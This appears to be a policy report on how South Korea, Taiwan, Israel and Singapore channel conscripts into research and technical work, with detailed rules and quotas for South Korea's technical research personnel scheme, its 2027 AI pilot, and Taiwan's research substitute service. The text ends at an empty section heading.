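# Military Conscription and Alternative Service as Channels for National AI Talent

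## Compulsory service and the start of a research career

Conscription is a legal duty to serve in the armed forces for a fixed period. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore impose it on men, and Israel imposes it on most Jewish men and women, starting at about the age when future scientists would enter university. These governments also want engineers and researchers, including people who can build and study AI systems, so each has made special arrangements for some technically gifted people. They may do research for a company or laboratory instead of soldiering, serve in a software or intelligence unit, or receive a deferment or exemption.

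The draft sorts men through a process that can take years. In Taiwan, officials register each man around the start of the year in which he turns 19, according to *服役須知* (2025), the handbook of the country's conscription department (內政部役政司). Doctors then class him as fit for regular service, fit only for substitute service, or exempt, and a lottery helps to settle his branch and his turn before the call-up order arrives. South Korea examines men at 19, according to Incheon National University's guide for students, *Military Service Examination Information*. Physical grades 1 to 3 lead to active duty, and grade 4 leads to supplementary service, which is mostly civilian work for public bodies. Men with grade 5 are liable only for wartime labour, and those with grade 6 are exempt.

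Alternative service is civilian work that the state accepts as fulfilling the military duty. Taiwan's statute, *替代役實施條例* (2021), applies the term to both auxiliary work for public agencies, such as the fire service, and scientific or industrial work at an approved employer. In this section, the term mainly refers to research.

Deferment is permission to serve later. South Korean students receive it automatically, since the university sends the authorities a list of everyone enrolled. A deferment can become permanent if the person passes the age at which liability ends, which in Taiwan is the end of the year he turns 36. A Taiwanese man cannot defer until then through study alone, because student deferment ends at 33 at the latest.

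Exemption releases a person from compulsory service. Most countries grant it on medical grounds, and some grant it to whole groups. Israel long exempted ultra-Orthodox men under a law that the courts found unconstitutional in 2017. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2024 that the law had expired in July 2023.

After discharge, former conscripts still owe reserve duty, which means the state can recall them for periods of military service, often well into their careers. Singapore may recall a man for up to 40 days a year until he is 40, or 50 if he is an officer, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *National Service obligation*. South Koreans spend eight years in the reserve. By June 2026, Taiwan had replaced a two-track system with a 14-day course for all its reservists, according to Focus Taiwan's *All Taiwanese reservists now must undergo 14-day intensive training* (2026). Taiwanese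 who did substitute service have a lighter load, normally one drill a year of at most five days, within eight years of leaving.

### Current terms of service

| Country | Who must serve | Full-time service | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Men | 18 months in the army or marines, 20 in the navy, 21 in the air force; 21 in social service | After examination at 19; students may defer |
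| Taiwan | Men | 12 months if born in 2005 or later; 4 months if born from 1994 to 2004 | From the year a man turns 19; students may defer |
| Israel | Most Jewish men and women | 32 months for men; 24 for women | At 18 |
| Singapore | Male citizens and permanent residents, with some exemptions for new residents | 24 months | At 18; no deferment for university |

The South Korean terms come from the Ministry of National Defense's *Obligation to serve in the military*. They are six months shorter than the terms they replaced, except for social service, which was cut by five months. Older university guides still print the longer terms. Taiwan, by contrast, has lengthened its service. In the Presidential Office's *President Tsai announces military force realignment plan* (2022), President Tsai Ing-wen called four months of training insufficient and restored the one-year term from 2024.

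Israel's mandatory term for men is 32 months, although accounts from 2024 often give 36. The security cabinet approved a 36-month term for men in July 2024, as Asia Business Daily's *Israel Extends Male Military Service to 36 Months, "Maintained for 8 Years"* reported, but the army was still asking for 36 months in July 2026. Parliament settled on 32, and The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset approves bill extending mandatory IDF service* reports that the bill postpones a planned cut to 30 months until the recruits of June 2029. Israel National News confirms that the 32 months apply to men. The figure for women comes from the Asia Business Daily article and may have changed since.

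In the Israeli debate, Brigadier General Shai Taib, who heads the army's personnel planning, told a parliamentary committee that a shorter compulsory term would force the army to deploy even more reservists. A cut that helps conscripts may therefore mean more reserve duty for older researchers, including some who run laboratories.

### The timing problem

Suppose a student starts a four-year degree at 18 and goes straight on to a five-year doctorate. With no draft he finishes at 27. Singapore's two years push that to 29, and Israel's 32 months to nearly 30. Reserve duty then takes further weeks out of the first research job. (Real degrees vary in length; the sum only shows the size of the shift.)

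South Korea and Taiwan let students defer service, which only delays the interruption. A South Korean may defer until age 24 for a four-year degree and until between 26 and 28 for graduate study, depending on the programme. The student in the example would finish his doctorate just as he reached that limit, then spend 18 months in the army when he should be starting his first research post. He could serve earlier by taking leave from university, as many students do, but he would return to his courses out of practice in mathematics after a year and a half away.

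From September 2023, Taiwan's education ministry told universities to let men born after 2004 complete a degree and their year of military service within four years, according to Taipei Times (2023). A student suspends his studies at the winter or summer break, serves for a year and returns, which leaves him three years of study to complete the degree.

Deferment probably also explains most of the gap between Taiwan's current and projected intakes of conscripts. The one-year term produced only 6,956 conscripts in 2024, and the Ministry of National Defense's *MND News References* (2025) gives a forecast of about 9,839 for 2025. The ministry had earlier projected 53,600 a year by 2029 (Taipei Times, March 2023). If the difference is mostly students who have yet to graduate, the longer term has affected few of Taiwan's future researchers so far, and any effect on their careers will appear only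 towards the end of the decade.

Economists have studied how much conscripts lose by this mainly through their later earnings. The age of enlistment also matters to the state because it affects what training recruits arrive with. A talented 18-year-old may know some programming but has no research training, whereas a 25-year-old with a master's degree can start doing research immediately, though the army may have no use for it. This difference seems to explain much of why South Korea and Taiwan, which let men study first, developed research jobs as a form of service, while Israel and Singapore, which take them at 18, built technical careers inside the armed forces. This is an inference from the enlistment rules, and each country's history and the kind of threat it faces must also matter.

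### Four routes

Research work can replace military service altogether. South Korea's technical research personnel have graduate degrees in science or engineering and work at state-approved institutions. Taiwan's research and development substitute service is open to conscripts with at least a master's degree. Both programs place researchers in the civilian economy for much longer than they would have served as soldiers. The South Korean term is 36 months, compared with 18 in the army, and the Taiwanese term is 18 months, compared with four months of military service for men born from 1994 to 2004.

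On this route, the employer and the conscript choose the work between them. In South Korea, the head of an approved company or institute selects candidates within a quota and sends their applications to the regional military manpower office, according to *Technical Research Personnel System*, guidance from KAIST, a leading science university. Taiwanese employers apply for posts in August, learn their allocation in November and then interview applicants. Taiwan's government sets only broad limits on the work. According to 內政部研發替代役專案辦公室's *研發替代役制度概要簡報* (2025), a briefing from the office that runs the scheme, a post must count as basic research, applied research or technical development, and a private employer must fit one of 22 industry categories. These include semiconductors and information services, but there is no separate category for AI, so a count by industry cannot show how many of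 these conscripts work on it.

How much an army loses by releasing a conscript for research depends on how many soldiers it needs. Taiwan created substitute service in 2000, when it had more conscripts than places. *兵役制度 Q&A*, a guide from Chung Yuan Christian University (中原大學), lists the conditions that the scheme must not harm the supply or quality of troops, or the fairness of the draft. KAIST's guidance has a similar condition, that research service stay small enough not to obstruct recruitment. Taiwan now needs more of its conscripts as soldiers, because Tsai's plan makes them the main source of a standing garrison force, and the government has closed research service to men born in 2005 or later. The agency then in charge, 內政部役政署, gave the supply of soldiers as its reason in *持續辦理 93年次以前出生役男申請研發替代役*, a press release on the 2023 intake.

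Early selection, by contrast, keeps the person in the armed forces. The military selects gifted school-leavers, trains them, and keeps many in a technical unit for longer than the compulsory term. The best-known case is Israel, which has Talpiot, a programme whose recruits complete a science degree before doing military research, and Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit. The state pays for training and gives up the immediate use of a fit recruit, and the civilian economy goes without that person for several years. In exchange, the military gets skilled work on its own problems, including secret ones that no outside employer could take on. Recruits can usually decline the longer commitment, but if they accept, commanders decide what they work on.

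Armies also need programmers and data analysts, and assigning ordinary conscripts to these jobs requires the least of the state, because they stay in the military and serve the normal term. The South Korean examination assigns each man an occupational category based partly on his qualifications, licences and university major. Taiwan's defence ministry likewise sends recruits to training according to their skills and the vacancies in its units. It is unclear how much this matching helps an AI specialist. By March 2025 Taiwan had trained 5,238 of its one-year conscripts in 14 specialties, and the three that the ministry named were infantry, armour and artillery. Conscripts also have little time to use their skills, since eight weeks of boot camp leave about ten months of a one-year term. The armed forces lose those skills at discharge, apart from reserve call-ups. The military chooses the work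 throughout, though a conscript with a sought-after qualification may have some say in his posting.

In Singapore's degree-linked schemes, the armed forces select conscripts early for digital or cyber work. Those who accept serve longer than the ordinary two years and earn credit towards a university degree while they serve.

A state can also defer a man's service for some years, or exempt him permanently, so that he can continue his studies or civilian work. The state then gets whatever work he and his university or employer choose, without a say in the choice, and he might have done much of it anyway. Taiwan lets men study abroad up to the age of 24 for a first degree, 27 for a master's and 30 for a doctorate. Winners of top prizes at the main international science olympiads may remain students until 30 for any degree if the education ministry recommends them for study abroad. Singapore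 does not let anyone defer service for university, so an 18-year-old Singaporean with a university place has to enlist first. However, it exempts foreign engineers and other men who gain permanent residence through its scheme for professionals and skilled workers.

Exemptions draw political objections that the other routes mostly avoid, because everyone else can see who is not serving. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Govt. Approves Extension of Mandatory Military Service* reported that when Israel's government moved to lengthen service in 2024, Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara said it would be unconstitutional to add years to the burden of those who serve without also recruiting religious students. Her concern was the ultra-Orthodox exemption, but excusing a software engineer from the draft would invite much the same complaint. Research service partly answers that complaint, since the researcher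 still serves, and for a longer term.

### Research service and conscientious objection

In many countries, "alternative service" suggests conscientious objectors working in hospitals instead of bearing arms. Taiwan offers both this kind of service and research service. A man who applies on religious grounds must have held his faith for at least two years and belong to a registered religious body. He submits an autobiography, a statement of reasons, a pledge and a certificate from that body. Research service does not depend on belief. The applicant needs a master's degree and an employer who wants him. If he was born from 1994 to 2004, he must also be fit for regular military service, so the army could have used him.

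In Taiwan, religious objectors and researchers both serve longer than ordinary conscripts. Among men born from 1994 to 2004 who are fit for regular service, soldiers serve four months, religious objectors six and researchers 18. Among men born in 2005 or later, soldiers serve 12 months and objectors 14, and Taiwan's conscription department lists no research option. A reasonable reading is that objectors serve the extra months to prove their sincerity, while researchers serve them in exchange for a civilian job in their own field.

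South Korea's Ministry of National Defense uses the heading "alternative service personnel" for conscripted police and firemen, and Taiwan's substitute service includes disaster relief and care of the elderly. National totals for alternative service are therefore a poor measure of how many conscripts do research, let alone AI research.

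## Research jobs in place of military service: South Korea

South Korea's technical research personnel, whom English-language news reports often call specialized research personnel, do three years of research instead of 18 months in the army. The Military Manpower Administration, which runs the draft, approves their employers under the Military Service Act. These employers are called designated institutions and may be companies, universities or laboratories.

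Conscripts who do research follow one of two tracks. Doctoral students start their service in their own university laboratories, while people with a master's degree serve in company research institutes or public laboratories. The official total for "industrial support personnel" is a poor guide to how many conscripts do research, because it also includes merchant seafarers and industrial technical personnel, who work for manufacturers, defence firms, farms and fisheries and need no graduate degree.

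### How doctoral students get in

A possible applicant for research service in place of military duty is a 26-year-old man who is working towards a doctorate in machine learning at Seoul National University's Graduate School of Data Science and whom draft doctors have found fit for active duty. His school is one of 112 whose students could apply in 2026, according to the selection notice from the National Research Foundation (한국연구재단), *2026년도 전기 자연계 대학원 전문연구요원 편입대상자 선발 공고* (2026). He must be able to complete three years of service by the end of the year in which he turns 35, so he has plenty of time. Applications for the first round closed on 26 May, with results due in July.

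An applicant needs at least grade 3 in a national test of Korean history, which counts only as pass or fail. The foundation then ranks applicants by their master's grades and their score in TEPS, an English test developed at Seoul National University. If g is the grade average in percent and t is the TEPS score out of 600, the total is 3g + t/2, with a maximum of 600. An average of 96.5% is worth 289.5 points, and a TEPS score of 520 adds 260, for a total of 549.5. A medal from an international science olympiad adds 15 points, the same as 30 extra marks in TEPS. Ties go to the applicant with the better grades, then the higher TEPS score, then to the younger applicant.

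The foundation gives no points for research, whether shown by publications, a proposal or a supervisor's opinion. English scores probably decide many cases. Graduate grades tend to bunch near the top, and if most applicants average between 90 and 100%, their grades can separate them by at most 30 points. TEPS scores from the pass mark of 268 up to 600 earn between 134 and 300 points, a range more than five times as wide. The foundation will accept other English tests from 2027, which will spare applicants some preparation but will not correct this imbalance unless the foundation also changes the weights.

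The foundation had 530 places in 2026, with 371 in the first round and 159 in the second. It reserves 60% for schools in and around Seoul and 40% for the rest of the country, and sets aside 5% of the total for basic medicine. Semiconductors have 50 reserved places, for which specialists check each applicant's major and, if necessary, the courses on his transcript. AI has no reserved places on the doctoral track, so data science students compete with chemists and civil engineers.

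Men whom draft doctors assign to supplementary service skip the ranking. The foundation accepts all of them who meet the basic conditions and does not count them against the quota of 530, so the scheme has more doctoral researchers than the quota.

KAIST and the other state institutes of science and technology choose their own students. The agency allotted 1,100 places in total to the doctoral track for 2026, so these institutes presumably take most of the 570 that the foundation does not fill.

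### How companies and institutes choose

Candidates on the master's track must first find a job, because the employer selects them. They usually need a master's degree, but men due for social service can enter with a bachelor's degree in natural sciences if they work at the research institute of a small or medium-sized company. This exception appears in KAIST's guidance, which cites rules from 2015 and 2016.

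The agency has to make sure the job really is research. Its management regulation, *전문연구요원 및 산업기능요원의 관리규정* (2021), defines a full-time researcher as someone who trained in the laboratory's field, carries out research projects directly and has no other duties. A research facility must have laboratories, equipment and its own space, separate from other departments. Without these definitions, a company could call an ordinary engineering office a research facility and staff it with conscripts.

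The two tracks therefore favor different people. A small AI company with an open place can hire the applicant who has built the most impressive system. A doctoral student with the same ability but poor English may be rejected, and would then have to reapply, look for a master's-track job or enlist.

### Thirty-six months of work

If the student wins a place and completes his doctoral coursework in February 2027, he can then enter the scheme, and his 36 months start on the day he enters. The rules below come from the agency's guide for the doctoral track, *2025 박사과정 전문연구요원 복무 안내서* (2025), which describes the scheme as it stood at the end of 2024.

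He still has to do basic military training, preferably within six months of entering. He can choose the date online, and the training counts towards the 36 months. If he misses it without good reason, he loses his place. Even if he had a good reason, the agency will not discharge him at the end of his term until he has done the training.

For the rest of his service, he works eight hours a day in the approved laboratory, normally from nine to six, or arranges his own 40-hour week with no more than 12 hours in a day. Every eight hours he falls short counts as a day of unauthorised absence. He must make up the time missed and then serve five times as much again, so two days of absence add 12 days to his term. If he accumulates eight or more days of absence over the whole term, he loses his place in the scheme and can face criminal charges, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison.

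A man doing research in place of military service may not do office administration or sales, take an executive post in a company, or accept a professorship, even at assistant level. The ban on executive posts matters in AI, where doctoral students often want to found companies. He may do other work in the evening if it does not interfere with his research.

His professor may also misuse him, for instance by assigning him work outside the approved field. The student must then report the professor to the agency within 30 days, under his real name, or risk an extension of his own service. The agency promises to protect people who report, and counsellors in its regional offices handle complaints about unfair treatment and violence. But the professor usually has a large say in whether the student gets his doctorate, which must discourage some students from reporting.

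The agency may permit up to a year of work abroad in total, of which at most three months count as service. For those months to count, the Korean and foreign institutions need a formal agreement, and in joint research they must share the costs and jointly own the results. An arrangement between the student and a foreign professor does not qualify, so an internship he found himself at an American AI company would not count as service.

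He has more freedom within South Korea, where he can spend up to two years on secondment, including at a laboratory that is not a designated institution if it is doing joint research with his own. In principle, this gives an excluded company some access to doctoral researchers through a shared project with their university. It is unclear how often this happens.

### Changing employer and losing the job

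Until recently, a doctoral student could do all 36 months at his university. A student who has entered since January 2023 must earn his doctorate within two years and then move to another designated institution for the rest of his term. That institution cannot be another graduate school or, under the guide's rules, a large company's laboratory. The student in the example would need his degree by early 2029 and would then work for about a year at a smaller company or a research institute.

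If the thesis takes longer, he can have up to three more years to finish it, but that time does not count as service. Older entrants may not be able to use all three years. A man born in 1994 who enters in 2026, for example, must complete his service by the end of 2029, so he can delay by a year at most, and by only a few months if he enters late in the year.

After finishing his degree, he has three months to find a new employer, and those months normally count as service. He can ask for another three, which do not count. If he has found nothing after six months, he loses his place in the scheme. The same deadlines apply when his university closes or loses its designation.

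The agency will also refuse a move if his departure would halt a key research project, or if he would be joining a rival laboratory in the same field and might take core technology with him. These limits protect the first employer and may be especially burdensome in machine learning, where researchers can easily take much of what they know to a competitor. He also cannot work for a close relative.

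Dismissal is the greatest danger for a researcher, because he normally loses his place and becomes liable for the draft again. To prevent this, he has to challenge the dismissal before a labour commission or a court and, within 30 days, apply to the agency to suspend the cancellation of his place. If he wins, he returns to his job or moves to another. The guide describes a man who proved to the labour commission that his dismissal was unfair but still lost his place because he had not asked the agency to suspend the cancellation.

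A man who drops out gets credit for the research he has done. He still owes the ordinary 18-month term multiplied by the share of the 36 months he did not complete. If he leaves after 24 months, he owes (36 − 24)/36 × 18 = 6 months in the army. If he leaves after 30, he owes three months, and because this is less than six, he does social service instead of joining the army. Each month of research therefore shortens his remaining service by half a month. That rate seems fair given the length of the two terms, but the threat of the draft still gives an employer more power over these researchers than over its other staff.

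Those who complete the 36 months then owe reserve duty, as ordinary conscripts do.

### Places for 2027

The agency published its 2027 allocation in June 2026. The overall numbers are the same as the 2026 numbers reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Military Manpower Administration Allocates 6,300 Industrial Support Personnel for Next Year* (2025).

| Group | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Research personnel, doctoral track | 1,100 | 1,100 |
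| Research personnel, master's track | 1,200 | 1,200, including 240 for AI |
| Industrial technical personnel | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Merchant seafarers | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 6,300 | 6,300 |

The 2027 split between the two research tracks comes from *韓國兵役政策* (楊博文, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that relays the Korean announcement. The total of 6,300 includes 270 places in farming and fishing as well as the seafarers, although *병무청, 인공지능·방산·반도체 등 첨단산업 중심 산업지원인력 6300명 배정* (오, 2026) presented all 6,300 as people for national strategic industries such as AI, defence, chips and batteries.

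The 240 AI places come out of the existing 1,200, so they leave fewer for other employers. The number also doesn't measure how much AI research conscripts do, because it excludes doctoral students in data science and master's graduates who train models at small software companies on ordinary places.

### Why large companies lost their researchers, and how they got them back

Large companies used to employ technical research personnel, but in 2013 the government stopped giving these companies new places, to secure researchers for small and medium-sized firms. It later restricted transfers so that nobody could start at a small firm and finish at a large one. According to Bizhankook's *Stop Wasting Time*, this made it practically impossible to serve at a large company, except for men in supplementary service. The scheme became in part a subsidy to smaller firms, and many came to depend on it.

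Large companies complained that young researchers could not do their service where the best equipment was, and that some went abroad instead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. South Korean politicians worried that their country was falling behind, which gave the companies' complaint political force.

The next month, about 30 members of parliament from both main parties prepared a bill to open the scheme to AI companies of any size, as The Asia Business Daily's *AI Talent Military Service Special Act Proposed* reported. Jeong Dong-young of the Democratic Party and Choi Hyung-doo of the People Power Party led the group. The bill would have required the government to extend designation to firms in AI and other advanced fields, and let it decide by decree who qualified. The head of Naver, which runs the country's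 main search engine, had asked for such a measure a week earlier. Park Sung-ho, who chairs an association of internet companies, told a parliamentary hearing that alternative service had helped South Korea build its own internet platforms.

Two more proposals followed. Lee Hae-min introduced a bill on service for AI specialists in March 2025. In April, Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party and 15 colleagues proposed letting young men work at AI companies for a fixed period instead of doing military service, according to MLex's *Work at AI firms in lieu of military service* (2025).

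The government did not need a new law to readmit large companies. According to Bizhankook, it can change how the scheme operates by decree and through the agency's own notices, but parliament would have to amend the Military Service Act to create new categories of alternative service. Readmitting the companies was therefore the easier part of the reform, and it came first.

At a meeting with science scholars and olympiad medallists on 5 February 2026, a student asked President Lee Jae-myung for more chances to do research during service. Lee replied that his government was reviewing an expansion of alternative service, and his senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, said talks with the Military Manpower Administration were under way. Financial News' *Lee* (2026) reports that the president also wanted to change the armed forces so that conscripts would learn advanced technology instead of wasting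 their youth.

Lee also suggested research units inside the military. According to Digital Today, Ha described these as groups of real researchers who would run experiments and put the results into operation. Such units would keep researchers in uniform and let the military choose their work, so they would be closer to Israel's technical units than to the existing scheme. Edaily's *'기술집약형 부사관' 신설* (2026) reported that the defence ministry set out a different plan in June 2026, which would let men choose between a short term as a conscript and a longer one as a specialist non-commissioned officer in a technical field.

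Lee had spoken of expanding alternative service, but the June notice did not raise the total number of places for 2027. The agency only redistributed places within that total.

### The AI pilot

The pilot runs from 2027 to 2029 and provides 240 master's-track places a year. Large companies get half, and government-funded and defence-industry laboratories share the other half. If every place is filled, 720 people will take part, 360 of them at large companies. Each serves 36 months, so the last would finish around the end of 2032.

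Under the notice, bodies that recommend employers to the agency also give extra points to AI laboratories, and the agency gives priority to AI institutes at mid-sized companies when it distributes places, according to Inven Global's *Game Companies Now Eligible for 'AI Specialized Research Personnel' Military Service Exemptions*. A large company must show "global AI R&D capability" and loses its places if it later falls short of the AI standards.

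To win a recommendation, a large company must also spend at least 5% of its sales revenue on research and development, work in a field where it does not compete directly with small and medium-sized firms, and provide objective evidence of research results. The condition on competition has the same purpose as the 2013 exclusion, which was to keep large companies from taking researchers whom small rivals need.

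In September 2026 Hwang Jung-a obtained the list of laboratories that the science ministry had recommended. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 이공계 대기업 9개 연구소 'AI병역특례' 81명 선정*, gives all nine:

| Company | Laboratory | Places |
|---|---|---|
| LG Electronics | ES | 21 |
| LG Electronics | Clothing science | 10 |
| LG Electronics | Water science | 10 |
| LG Electronics | Food science | 10 |
| LG Electronics | Seocho | 10 |
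| HD Hyundai Robotics | Company research institute | 10 |
| Samsung Medison | Research institute | 5 |
| Samsung Electronics | SAIT | 3 |
| Samsung Electronics | Samsung Research | 2 |

Together they have 81 of the 120 places, and LG Electronics alone has 61. No internet platform or game company is on the list, although Naver had lobbied for the change and the games industry had publicly welcomed it. According to *AI 연구하며 병역 이행…대기업 병역 특례 14년 만에 다시 열린다* (윤, 2026), some unnamed large companies applied but failed to meet the conditions.

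Hwang blames the conditions for the 39 empty places and wants the government to relax them. She is probably partly right, since the conditions did keep some applicants out, but they do not explain why the companies that were accepted requested so few people. Samsung Electronics, one of the country's largest employers of engineers, requested only five. Nothing published so far establishes why. Its central laboratories may prefer to hire people with doctorates, whom the pilot was not designed to bring in, or they may have been cautious about a programme with only three years to run.

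The 81 places were also only a recommendation. The Military Manpower Administration was due to make the final selection in November 2026, and it could approve fewer laboratories or give them fewer people. It announced the previous year's allocation to employers on 30 December, so the detailed figures may come late in the year. The places are for 2027, so the pilot has not yet produced any research, and its effect on South Korean AI is still unknown.

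### What counts as AI work

The science ministry lists all 81 people as AI staff, but the names of their laboratories make this doubtful. Clothing, water and food science account for 30 places, and the ES laboratory, which appears to belong to LG's heating and cooling business, accounts for another 21. So nearly two-thirds of the places are in research on household appliances and building equipment.

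Some of that work may be serious machine learning. A researcher could train a model to recognise fabrics from a washing machine's sensor data, or to predict how much cooling a building will need. Another researcher in the same laboratory could spend three years on pumps and detergents and do only a little data analysis at the end. Both would count as filling AI places.

None of the three conditions for large companies concerns AI, so they do not help to tell these jobs apart. The requirement of global AI capability is more relevant, but when the agency announced the pilot, it had not yet explained the requirement in detail. The requirement also applies to the company or laboratory, whereas for the semiconductor reserve on the doctoral track, a specialist checks what each person has studied. A similar check on each AI researcher's project would give the government a much better idea of what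 research it was getting.

The condition on competition may even steer places away from core AI work. South Korea has many small companies that write AI software, so a large internet company would struggle to show that it does not compete with them. Few small companies compete with LG in refrigerators or large air-conditioning systems. This could help explain why appliance laboratories did so well, although the recommendations alone are not enough to prove it.

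The 240 AI places a year are posts that the state has labelled as AI. The people in them may range from specialists who build large models to product engineers who use standard tools, so comparisons with other countries' AI workforces should not treat the figure as a number of AI researchers.

### Soldiers, researchers and fairness

The defence ministry has had reason to dislike the scheme, because it needs soldiers and the supply of young men is shrinking. The standing forces fell from 639,000 in the 2012 defence white paper to about 500,000 in the 2022 edition, according to *데이터로 보는 병역자원*, written for the National Assembly Library by 손여옥 and 황하기 (2023). Part of the fall was deliberate, since a defence reform law had set a target of 500,000 for 2020. But the birth rate will make even that number hard to sustain. At 2022 rates, South Korean women would have an average of 0.78 children, and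 the boys born that year will reach the draft examination in 2041.

In 2016 the defence ministry announced that it would phase out the scheme by 2023. Science universities and their students protested, and the science ministry objected. They argued that regular military service would interrupt research at its most productive stage, and that good students would go to foreign graduate schools if they could no longer combine a doctorate with their service. In 2019 the government settled for a smaller cut, which reduced the master's track from 1,500 places a year to the current 1,200 and left the doctoral track unchanged.

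The figures support the universities, because abolition would do very little to solve the shortage. If all 2,300 researchers who enter each year served 18 months as soldiers instead, the forces would have about 3,450 more people at any one time, or 0.7% of 500,000. The 240 in the AI pilot would add 360. The ministry could reasonably answer that many small exceptions add up, but the same calculation for all 6,300 industrial support personnel gives about 9,450 soldiers, still under 2% of the total.

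The scheme's fairness is harder to settle with numbers. A researcher lives at home, earns a salary and builds his career while other men his age live in barracks. Competition for places is strong and graduates of leading universities do well in it, so critics call the scheme a privilege for the elite, as 楊博文 notes. Discontent with military service can add to resentment of the scheme. In a 2022 Hankook Research survey cited in the same article, 62% of men aged 18 to 29 called service a waste of time. President Lee told the young scientists in February that the career gap can understandably feel unfair, although he was referring to the burden on men who serve, not the researchers' advantage.

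Supporters reply that, in return for their advantage, researchers serve twice as long as soldiers under rules that no ordinary employee would accept. They also cite the national interest, and the National Research Foundation gives uninterrupted research and national competitiveness as the scheme's purpose. The first argument has some merit, because researchers face tight limits on absence, outside work and travel, and risk being drafted if they are dismissed. But these burdens may not match the hardship of army life, since a man who would have stayed in the laboratory anyway gives up much less than a soldier does, even over 36 months.

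The reform of the doctoral track weakened this objection. Under the old rules, a student could fulfill his whole duty while studying for his own degree at his own university. Now he spends the last year at a company institute or another research site, which is easier to present as service to the country.

The AI pilot may revive the argument. Working at a small firm that struggles to recruit looks like a contribution in exchange for exemption from active duty, but many graduates would compete for a job at Samsung or LG even without a draft. The government justifies these posts by claiming that the people who fill them would otherwise leave the country or work outside AI research, but the pilot as designed has no comparison group to test this.

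## Research jobs in place of military service: Taiwan

Taiwan's research and development substitute service places conscripts in research posts for 18 months. It is open to men born from 1994 to 2004 who hold at least a master's degree. Employers compete for permission to hire conscripts, who then look for jobs with the approved employers. The program has no contest among conscripts like South Korea's ranking of doctoral candidates.

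The scheme was originally more military, and National Taiwan University's page *Research and Development and Industry Reserve Substitute Service Draftees* gives its former name as the Defense Industry Reserve Duty System. In 2008 the government made it a form of substitute service, with a fund that employers pay into. The new name doesn't mention defence, and when officials from the Interior Ministry's conscription department (內政部役政司) toured Germany in 2009 to persuade Taiwanese men abroad to come home and serve, they described the aim as stronger industrial research and competitiveness. Since 2016 some start-up founders have been able to serve in their own companies, which South Korea's ban on executive posts would rule out.

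### How employers obtain places

The Interior Ministry's rules for the 2027 intake, *116年度研發替代役員額申請暨審查作業實施計畫* (2026), set an application fee of NT$6,000 for employers (about US$186 at the late-2024 exchange rate) and exclude companies with mainland Chinese investment. A panel scores each research plan, which needs 70 to pass, and rejects any non-research posts. Employers new to the scheme also submit their recent patents, papers and new products.

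A formula then sets the number of places:

places = R/2 × (b + c + p)%

R is the number of research staff the employer has in Taiwan, including conscripts already there. The base score b comes from the reviews, c is worth up to 20 points for the employer's record in the scheme, and p is worth up to 10 points for fit with government policy. An employer also cannot request more than R/2 minus the number of conscripts it already has.

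For example, a company with 80 researchers, 10 of them conscripts, may request at most 30 more. If it scores 50, 12 and 4, a total of 66, it gets 66% of 40, which the ministry rounds up to 27. The four policy points could come from an endorsement under the government's AI infrastructure programme. Without those points, the company would get 25, two fewer. The ministry can still adjust the result to fit the national quota.

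### Finding a match

Candidates post their CVs on the ministry's website, employers post vacancies, and either side can propose an interview. In 2025 the ministry ran three rounds between February and June. In each round a man could name only one employer, and the two had to have agreed terms beforehand. Once the employer confirmed him, he could not switch, and the ministry penalised employers that broke the agreement. Officials then compared his training with the employer's research plan. A law or literature graduate could qualify if the plan required that training.

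A successful candidate signs a contract and chooses a starting date after he graduates. His service has three stages. The pay figures below come from a May 2025 briefing by 內政部役政司.

| Stage | Length | Monthly pay | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 1 to 4 weeks | NT$6,990 | The fund |
| Research post on conscript pay | To the end of month 4 | NT$25,965 with a master's; NT$31,765 with a doctorate | The fund, from the employer's fees |
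| Same post on an employment contract | 14 months | Negotiated | The employer |

The first two stages together last exactly as long as the military service they replace. During the second stage, the employer pays the fund a monthly fee. From the 2026 intake, the fee is NT$46,700 for a man with a master's degree and NT$52,500 for a man with a doctorate. On the 2025 scales, pay, bonus and insurance for a man with a master's cost NT$30,939, which leaves about a third of the fee for training and administration. The state science council pays the fee for postdoctoral researchers it funds, according to the Interior Ministry's Department of Conscription Administration (內政部役政司).

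In the third stage, labour law governs his job, but he remains a conscript. He may not spend more than half his service abroad. He can take foreign holidays only in this stage, once a year and for at most eight days.

After discharge, he must attend short annual drills as a member of the substitute-service reserve. Under rules published in March 2025 by the Interior Ministry's conscription department (內政部役政司), the ministry can lengthen these drills, and in an emergency or war it can recall him for 30 days at a time, or longer if necessary. TVBS News' *Taiwan revises military service rules, expands mobilization* (2025) reported that the change removed a cap of 60 days a year, and that opposition politician Chang Chi-kai warned about the effects of taking people away from their jobs.

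### Shorter service and the demand for research posts

Men born before 1994 could serve one year as a soldier or three years as a researcher, a difference of 24 months. Men born from 1994 to 2004 owe only four months of military training, while research service takes 18 months, a difference of 14. The extra time has fallen, but research service now lasts four and a half times as long as the military option, up from three times.

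The government's plan for substitute service from 2018 to 2020 directed these younger men to the four months of military training and let them do substitute service only for family or religious reasons, as 內政部役政司 explained. The government then opened research service to them in 2019. The May 2025 briefing gives the number of applicants before and after:

| Year | Applicants | Share of eligible applicants from ten leading universities |
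|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,408 | 64.9% |
| 2019 | 1,021 | 65.6% |
| 2020 | 3,458 | 76.1% |
| 2021 | 4,790 | 74.5% |
| 2022 | 4,549 | 77.1% |
| 2023 | 5,001 | 76.4% |
| 2024 | 5,178 | 78.6% |
| 2025, to 28 April | 4,481 | 79.3% |

The collapse in applications in 2019 probably reflects a shortage of eligible men. Most people finishing a master's degree that year were born in 1994 or 1995, and the scheme had only just opened to them. Applications then rose well above the 2018 level, so the scheme still appealed to many men after the cut to four months. The cut may still have made it less attractive, because chip companies were hiring heavily for much of this period, which would have increased applications anyway.

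The return to a one-year term should make research jobs more attractive, but the men who owe that year cannot apply. The effect on troop numbers helps to explain why the government excluded them. Releasing 2,600 men a year from four months of training leaves the army with about 870 fewer soldiers at any one time. Releasing the same number from a full year would leave it with 2,600 fewer, about a quarter of the one-year conscripts it expected in 2025.

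Because candidates need a master's degree, the closure takes years to have an effect. In its press release on the 2023 intake, 內政部役政署 put the delay at six years or more. According to the 2025 briefing, a fair number of participants were still expected until about 2029.

### Two graduates in June 2027

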